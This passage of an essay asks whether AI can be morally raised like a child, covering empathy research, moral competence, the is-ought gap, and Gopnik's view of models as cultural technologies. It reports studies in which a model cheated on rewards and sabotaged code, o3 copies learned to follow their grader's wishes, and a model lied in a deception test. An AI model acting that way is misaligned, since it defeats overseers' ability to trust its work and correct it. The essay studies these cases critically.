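Shame works like fear in this scheme, because it is the expectation of a social punishment such as scorn. Suppose the robot is in a hurry and could push past someone. Its hope of arriving early is 0.5 and its shame at the scolding it expects is 0.7, so the idea of pushing scores 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the robot waits. If it pushes anyway and nobody scolds it, its shame turns into relief and it learns that pushing can be pleasant, so this kind of shame only teaches the robot not to get caught.

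Balkenius and colleagues have a better way to handle the victim's cry, which is to make other people's emotional reactions rewards and punishments in themselves. The robot would then find a cry of pain unpleasant whether or not anyone blamed it. This answers Yudkowsky's objection directly, by building in part of what a kind upbringing relies on in children. But the paper is an outline, and they did not build a robot with all seven abilities. Such a robot could also avoid the unpleasant sound by covering its microphones. People look away from suffering too, but they usually know that it continues.

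In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), published by the AI company Conjecture, Beren Millidge argues that empathy did not have to evolve for its social benefits. A brain has to learn which situations lead to pain or pleasure, and it generalises from one situation to similar ones. Seeing someone else stub a toe is a bit like stubbing your own, so the brain's estimate of how bad that is carries over. If he is right, a machine that learns to predict its own rewards might develop some empathy without anyone having to build it in.

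Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*. He thinks the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that are alike in some ways, such as tofu and feta. His view of desires suggests a further problem. Suppose your brain predicts a reward of −1 when you see somebody else stub a toe, because that is the reward when you stub your own. Nothing happens to you, so the actual reward is 0. If the brain corrects a tenth of its error each time, as the biscuit robot's program did, its prediction shrinks to −0.9 after you see this once and to about −0.12 after twenty times. Empathy that arose by accident would therefore wear off with experience. Most people's empathy doesn't wear off, which suggests that something inborn maintains it, unless people find enough other reasons to keep minding.

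Some researchers have tried to produce empathy by making a network treat itself and others alike. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) looks for an artificial version of mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal does something and when it watches another do it. The study identified conditions in which such patterns appear in small networks playing a cooperative game. But a network can represent two things in the same way without caring about either, and knowing what someone is about to do also helps a person who wants to rob them.

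Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) directly trained language models to make their internal activity when processing text about themselves more similar to their activity when processing matching text about someone else. In one test, a burglar asked which of two rooms to search, and the model could protect a valuable object by lying. The training reduced one small model's share of deceptive answers from 74% to 17%. The effect is large, but telling a burglar where the valuables are doesn't clearly show empathy. The model might have stopped distinguishing the burglar from itself and answered as though it were choosing a room to search.

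All these attempts imitate a small part of what might make people kind. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* recommends finding out why we trust some people and copying the brain processes responsible. One reader replied that there is a massive gap between the behaviours that evolve or appear early in life and the hard part of making an AI safe. That seems right, since a toddler who feels sympathy still needs a moral education before being trusted with other people's lives. *Not just for therapy chatbots* argues that a moral AI would need compassion with a real emotional component, as well as an ability to recognise suffering, but nobody has worked out how to supply the emotional component.

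### Whether human text can stand in for it

Yudkowsky used the word "apple" as one of his examples when he wrote about levers in 2008. Researchers used to put the word into a program's store of knowledge and link it to words like "fruit". He pointed out that this gave the program nothing like a person's knowledge of apples, because in a person the word activates a vast amount of machinery for recognising, handling and eating them.

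Language models have since acquired a good deal of that knowledge from text. A model can suggest how to get an apple down from a tree, or explain what happens to a sliced one left on a table. Nobody programmed this knowledge in by hand, so at least some of the machinery behind words can be learned from words. A model might also learn the machinery behind a kind upbringing this way, because to predict stories well it has to learn how people respond to gratitude, unfairness and a crying child. It would then have something like what a child inherits before anyone began to teach it values.

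*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) takes a position between the two sides. Living things have values because they must keep themselves alive. An animal spits out a bitter berry because its ancestors evolved a sense of taste that rejected many poisons. Language models have no life to maintain, so in Heylighen's view they have no drives of their own and take their goals from users. But they absorb human values from their training text, and the practical task is to get them to apply those values intelligently.

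I doubt that models are as free of goals as Heylighen thinks. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, training led the copies of o3 to follow their supposed grader's wishes without a user asking them to. His claim about the values in text has better support. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model responded differently to the same rewards depending on whether the researchers had told it that cheating was allowed. Nobody programmed that difference, so the model had probably learned it from text. This is a conditional response to upbringing, of the kind that Yudkowsky thought engineers would have to design deliberately. The pretraining experiments also support Heylighen's claim, since fairly small amounts of text changed how models chose in situations they had not met before.

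Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. The comparison is fair for feelings but less convincing for behaviour. An actor who plays a drunk can drive home safely afterwards because he is sober and has aims apart from the role. If a language model always responded to suffering as a kind person would, even when it was acting on its own and nobody was checking, it would be hard to say what other aims it had. Their argument is strongest if training gives the model a further aim, such as pleasing its grader, and the model acts kindly only to serve that aim.

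A child normally inherits one set of dispositions, but a model learns from text to imitate the callous boys' indifference as well as other children's sympathy. If Byrnes is right about desires, a kind character that developers select in post-training would also need some continuing reward whenever the model keeps learning. The lack of such a reward may partly explain why the compassion for animals that Brazilek and Tidmarsh taught a model faded during unrelated training.

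Researchers could test whether pretraining supplies the machinery for moral learning by comparing two models. They would pretrain one on ordinary text and the other on text in which descriptions of how people react to kindness and cruelty had been replaced, as far as possible, with an equal amount of other material. Both models would then get the same moral training and face unfamiliar situations. If the second model applied the lessons just as well, human reactions in the text would not be what makes a model teachable. If only the first model could apply them, the text would be supplying part of the machinery that Yudkowsky thought only evolution had supplied.

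## What moral competence needs beyond learned behaviour

Suppose developers overcame all these difficulties and built a household robot that behaved like a well-brought-up child. It would share, keep its promises and apologise when it upset someone. Several philosophers and psychologists have given reasons to think it would still lack something important.

### The gluten-free loaf

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, imagines a robot that looks after an elderly patient. The patient mustn't eat gluten but sometimes forgets, so the robot learns from examples to step in when he tries to buy bread. Then gluten-free bread comes on the market. A human carer would see no reason to stop him from buying it. But the robot may have learned only to react to things that look like bread, in which case it will keep stopping him. It could also make a worse mistake,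 which Graff doesn't mention, and let the patient pour soy sauce over his dinner because it looks nothing like bread, although most soy sauce contains wheat.

Any finite set of examples fits indefinitely many ways of continuing. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrated this with a pupil who is taught to keep adding 2 and does so correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004 and 1,008. Explaining the rule with another rule doesn't solve the problem, since the pupil can misunderstand that one too. Wittgenstein thought people nevertheless continue in the same way because they share a *form of life*, a background of common reactions and customs. Some of this background has to exist before any teaching can start. For example, a child who didn't look where her mother was pointing could hardly learn what anything was called.

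Graff argues that moral competence depends on noticing which features of a situation matter, and that no list of rules covers them all. People can learn to notice them from a limited number of examples because they share enough biology and upbringing with their teachers to see the point. Machines share neither with us, so they may take the wrong lesson from the same examples.

Graff accepts that a machine could in principle act as well as a good person, but he argues that we couldn't reliably tell in advance whether it would. We judge a person's moral understanding partly by the reasons she gives and her tone of voice, and we can correct her by asking how she would feel in someone else's place. With a machine we have only its record, which can mislead. Image-recognition programs with excellent scores have mistaken a panda for a gibbon after changes to the picture that people can barely see.

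More examples helped machines learn to recognise images and write prose, but Graff argues that a moral situation is much harder to put into a training example, because it may include sights, sounds and years of shared memories. Society also keeps changing, so new situations will differ from the old examples.

That is a fair answer if training consists of examples labelled "right" or "wrong", which is what Graff had in mind. But a teacher who shares a language with the learner can say, "It's the gluten that matters, not the bread." LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust agreement in values requires language. He points out that children are intelligent agents whom adults only partly control, and that people have always passed on subtle values to them largely by talking. He thinks that inferring values from behaviour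 alone, as inverse reinforcement learning does, isn't enough because it runs into Wittgenstein's problem too. LaCroix claims only that language is necessary, so a machine that can talk won't automatically share our values. Still, a robot built on a language model would have been trained on text about why some people avoid gluten, and its owner could explain whatever that text left out.

Language also strengthens Graff's case, because a good explanation is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. It is hard for a person to explain something well without understanding it, but a language model can produce a good explanation because it has read many similar ones. Kasat and colleagues suspected this of the models that scored so well on Kohlberg's stages. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise existing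 tests for relying too much on ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features, and for doing little to check whether a model notices that it needs more information.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Researchers could test the robot's competence by changing one thing at a time. They could swap the loaf for a gluten-free one, change the loaf's shape, or put soy sauce in the basket without comment. If the robot reacted to the gluten and not to the shape, it would have learned the right lesson about gluten, whatever its form of life.

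So Graff is right that a good record isn't enough, but he is too pessimistic about finding out more. His argument is strongest for personal relationships, where what matters may be something in two people's past that no tester would think to vary. He accepts that machines might do some impersonal jobs, such as dividing scarce medical supplies after a disaster, though he would want them to follow written rules at least in part. He doesn't extend this to every public decision. The Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and several politicians and journalists partly blamed officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms.

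### From what people do to what they ought to do

A robot could generalise exactly as its teachers would and still have bad values, if its teachers had them. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) argues that observing people can never by itself produce ethical principles. "Few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical" is a bad argument because its premise contains nothing about what is ethical. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people display would fill that gap, but this premise is false, since most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery.

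Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They say that on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people and become a "demon wheelchair". Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016 and soon repeated their racist remarks. The wheelchair turned out better because its designers chose better people for it to learn from, so the ethical judgment was in their choice and not in the learning.

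The self-driving-car model that Kleiman-Weiner worked on raises the same issue, since it learns from the public's answers to dilemmas about crashes. If the public values the lives of some minority less, the cars will give those lives less weight. The designers can keep race out of the dilemmas, but that is an ethical decision they can't get from the data.

Boyles, whose version of the argument relies on Hume, adds that a machine will come across many moral theories and have no grounds for preferring one. The machine also can't learn from observation whose views should count, for example whether to include those of children or animals.

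Kim and colleagues mention that parents successfully reward children for behaviour the parents already consider right, so the same argument might seem to count against children. The researchers accept such rewards as a way of teaching a machine but deny that this amounts to genuine ethical reasoning, because they are asking what justifies a principle, not how somebody learns it.

That distinction is correct, but it also shows why the argument doesn't rule out moral learning in children. A girl may believe that 7 × 8 = 56 because her teacher told her. The teacher's word doesn't make the sum true, but she can use it in other calculations and may later find out how to check it. Likewise, a boy may come to think that hitting is wrong because his parents scolded him. The scolding caused him to hold a principle he can now reason from, but he didn't deduce that principle from the fact that they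 scolded him. Hume's point is about which arguments are valid, and learning isn't an argument. If a child can acquire a principle without deducing it from facts, a machine could in theory do the same.

Boyles might answer that a moral agent should be able to justify its principles. But a child asked why hitting is wrong will say that it hurts, which is another fact. That fact supports his conclusion only if people shouldn't hurt one another, and neither he nor his parents can derive that principle from facts alone. Boyles has also used this argument, which comes from Hume, against top-down machines, which have principles from the start. Since the objection applies equally to machines that learn, machines that follow rules, and people, it gives us no reason to think worse of the machines that learn.

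However, the argument does succeed against designers who defend a machine's values by saying it learned them accurately from people. Oliveira and colleagues' cooking agents may have matched the altruism of two groups of players, but that wouldn't show how altruistic an agent should be. Parents can't defend a child's values this way either, because a child can learn bad values as accurately as good ones.

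Kim and colleagues would give the machine independently justified principles, such as respect for autonomy, and let it use observation to find out whether an action satisfies them. For instance, it could find out whether a woman agreed to have her letters opened, which determines whether opening them violates her autonomy. This avoids the fallacy, but the machine is then only as good as the principles its designers chose. People who escape the morality they grew up with usually do so by questioning it. Even three-year-olds seem to distinguish what people approve of from what is right, judging by their answers about hitting.

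### A childhood without an adulthood

Parents expect this questioning and often welcome it, because they are bringing up someone who will one day make her own decisions. Pritchard (2012), in *Moral Machines?*, asks whether there could be a comparable story of development and education for a machine that remains short of full moral agency. We take children's moral development seriously because we hope they will become full moral agents, who can answer for what they do. Wallach and Allen, whose book he was reviewing, wanted to make progress towards machines that are full moral agents but allowed that engineers might never build one.

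Parents give a child a little more freedom each year as she shows that she can handle it, and meanwhile they take the blame for many of her mistakes. If a machine will never mature morally, it isn't clear how much freedom it should eventually have, and someone else will always have to answer for what it does.

One possible reply to Pritchard is that a learner can improve without growing up. A guide dog's trainer, for example, knows in advance what the dog should learn to do. This reply works well enough for machines with narrow jobs. It works less well for a general assistant, because people will bring it moral problems that its developers never thought of, and sometimes it should question its instructions.

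*Raising good robots* (Rini, 2017) uses teenagers as a model for what machines should become. The machines would start with our norms, because we wouldn't allow anything else, but would come to reflect on them and reach their own conclusions. Rini takes from the philosopher Sara Ruddick the idea that good parents try to raise a person who can reflect on what is right and explain it, rather than a copy of their own beliefs. The philosopher David Velleman holds that a parent can fail a child by refusing to discuss her moral choices with her, as well as by neglecting her material needs.

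Rini concludes that we should argue with intelligent machines but accept moral decisions of theirs that we dislike, if they can give intelligible reasons. A reason is intelligible if we can see why someone might find it persuasive, even if we don't. Rini thinks we should intervene only to prevent obvious and immediate harm, and that we shouldn't reprogram the machines to change their minds.

Rini reaches this position by rejecting two others. The first is to let machines work out for themselves what is objectively right. She imagines robots that are as careful not to damage sofas as we are not to hurt babies. We couldn't tell whether they had discovered something we are too limited to see or had gone badly wrong, and she thinks we would shut them down in either case.

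The second is to make machines share human morality permanently. Rini objects that a thinking machine might one day ask why we made it that way, and our only honest answer would be that it suited us. She thinks this would make the machine suffer, since a machine that reasons as we do will understand resentment and oppression. But a mind can understand a feeling without having it, as Jones and colleagues' study of boys with psychopathic tendencies suggested.

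### Parents who can rewrite the child

Rini has identified a real conflict, even without the suffering. People have improved their morality partly because new generations rejected parts of the old one, but developers have good reasons to prevent a machine from doing the same. Minai wants an agent to find it intolerable to violate its early values, while Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model for openness to correction. These two aims conflict with each other, and neither leaves a machine much room to correct itself.

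A machine that can revise its values can also make them worse, as an agent did in simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. Parents take this risk with every child, but whether developers should accept it too is an open question.

Parents can't really stop a child from rejecting their views, because they can't edit her brain. By the time she starts, they have usually known her for more than ten years, and her mind works much like theirs. Developers may have known a new model for only a few months, and any fault in its values will be in every copy.

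Rini's safeguards also seem too weak for language models. A model can give intelligible reasons for almost anything, so asking for reasons won't filter out much. The harm it does may also be neither obvious nor immediate. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model sabotaged code, and a real company might not notice such damage for months.

The comparison with parenting therefore doesn't justify giving present machines a teenager's freedom, but it suggests a compromise. Parents let children disagree long before they let them act on the disagreement. A twelve-year-old girl can tell her parents that eating meat is wrong, and refuse to eat it, without controlling the family's shopping. Developers could similarly let a model object and decline to take part, while keeping the power to stop or retrain it. People could then learn from the model's objections when it was right.

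For this to work, developers would have to avoid training away every objection they disliked. Otherwise the model would learn either to agree with them or to keep its disagreement to itself. The compromise also leaves Pritchard's question partly unanswered, because a machine that its developers can always overrule still has the status of a minor. Developers would have a reason to give up that power only if they could check a model's values much better than they can now.

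### Libraries and learners

More basically, the psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that large language models are the kind of learner that could question anything. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares such models with writing, libraries and markets, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know without itself knowing anything. Individual people can form new beliefs and values, while cultural technologies organise those values and pass them on.

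If this is right, raising a language model like a child makes no more sense than raising a library that way. A model trained on the writings of a slave-owning society could repeat any objections to slavery they contained, but it couldn't come up with one if they contained none.

The evidence comes mainly from tasks about objects, not morality. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, asked 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several models how to do a job without the usual tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The teapot is the right answer because you can trace around its base. In a separate task they had to say which object goes best with a compass, and there the ruler is right. This is how often they chose correctly:

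| | Which object goes with the tool | Which object could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Yiu and colleagues treated the first task as a measure of imitation, since people often mention rulers and compasses together, and the second as a measure of innovation. They also described research with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right block, or sometimes the right pair of blocks, is on it. Four-year-olds worked out how it operated by trying blocks. The language models were given a written account of what the children had done and seen, but failed to work out the principle.

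These results have dated quickly. GPT-4 was already only nine points behind the children at replacing tools, while the older text-davinci-003 hardly ever succeeded. In the blicket task, the models also had to rely on someone else's experiments, which is a handicap for people too. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and newer models a similar machine and let them choose their own tests. Only two of the four objects, the "nexioms", affected the machine. In some trials either nexiom turned it on, and in others it needed both.

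The task allows 32 possible explanations (16 sets of objects, each with two rules). Each test has only two outcomes, so no strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than five tests. This is how often people and two of the six models identified both the objects and the rule:

| | Either nexiom is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
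| deepseek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and when both nexioms were needed, its successful attempts took slightly fewer tests (about ten, versus eleven). Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models fell short of the best people, but they had defined the best people as those who got everything right. The study included no children. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model agents, like adults, had trouble when the machine needed a combination of objects. The agents also didn't explore as openly as young children do.

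Another result from Samiei and colleagues supports Gopnik's emphasis on acting for oneself. When both nexioms were needed, 69% of adults who saw the results of their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who just watched and 12% of those who proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's. Pretraining resembles watching, because the model learns from accounts of what other people tried.

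Yiu and colleagues accepted that systems that act on the world and revise their model of it are closer to children, although the ones they tested did poorly. Reinforcement learning brings language models closer to this, because a model trained this way on programming tasks learns from the results of its own attempts. Farrell and Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. That is difficult to reconcile with Højmark and colleagues' finding that copies of o3 increasingly acted on what they believed their grader wanted, which a social technology such as a library doesn't do.

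However, trial and error on programming tasks teaches a model about code. The moral equivalent would be learning how its conduct affects people, but a model in training usually learns only how its grader scored it. According to a presidential column for the Association for Psychological Science, reinforcement learning agents pursue goals their programmers set, whereas a truly intelligent system should recognise when the world has changed and its values should change too. The o3 copies did acquire a tendency nobody intended, but it grew because it raised their scores, not because they had found a reason for it. Agents trained by trial and error are therefore a much better counterexample to Gopnik's argument about discovering facts than to her argument about creating values.

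Researchers could test the second part directly by training an agent to share out a resource by a rule that is fair at first, then changing the circumstances so that the rule hurts one of the people involved. The agent would see that person's complaints, but its score would still depend on following the rule. If it proposed a better rule anyway, it would be doing something a library can't. The rule would need to be as unfamiliar as a blicket detector, because a model's training text already includes what people think of most ordinary kinds of unfairness.
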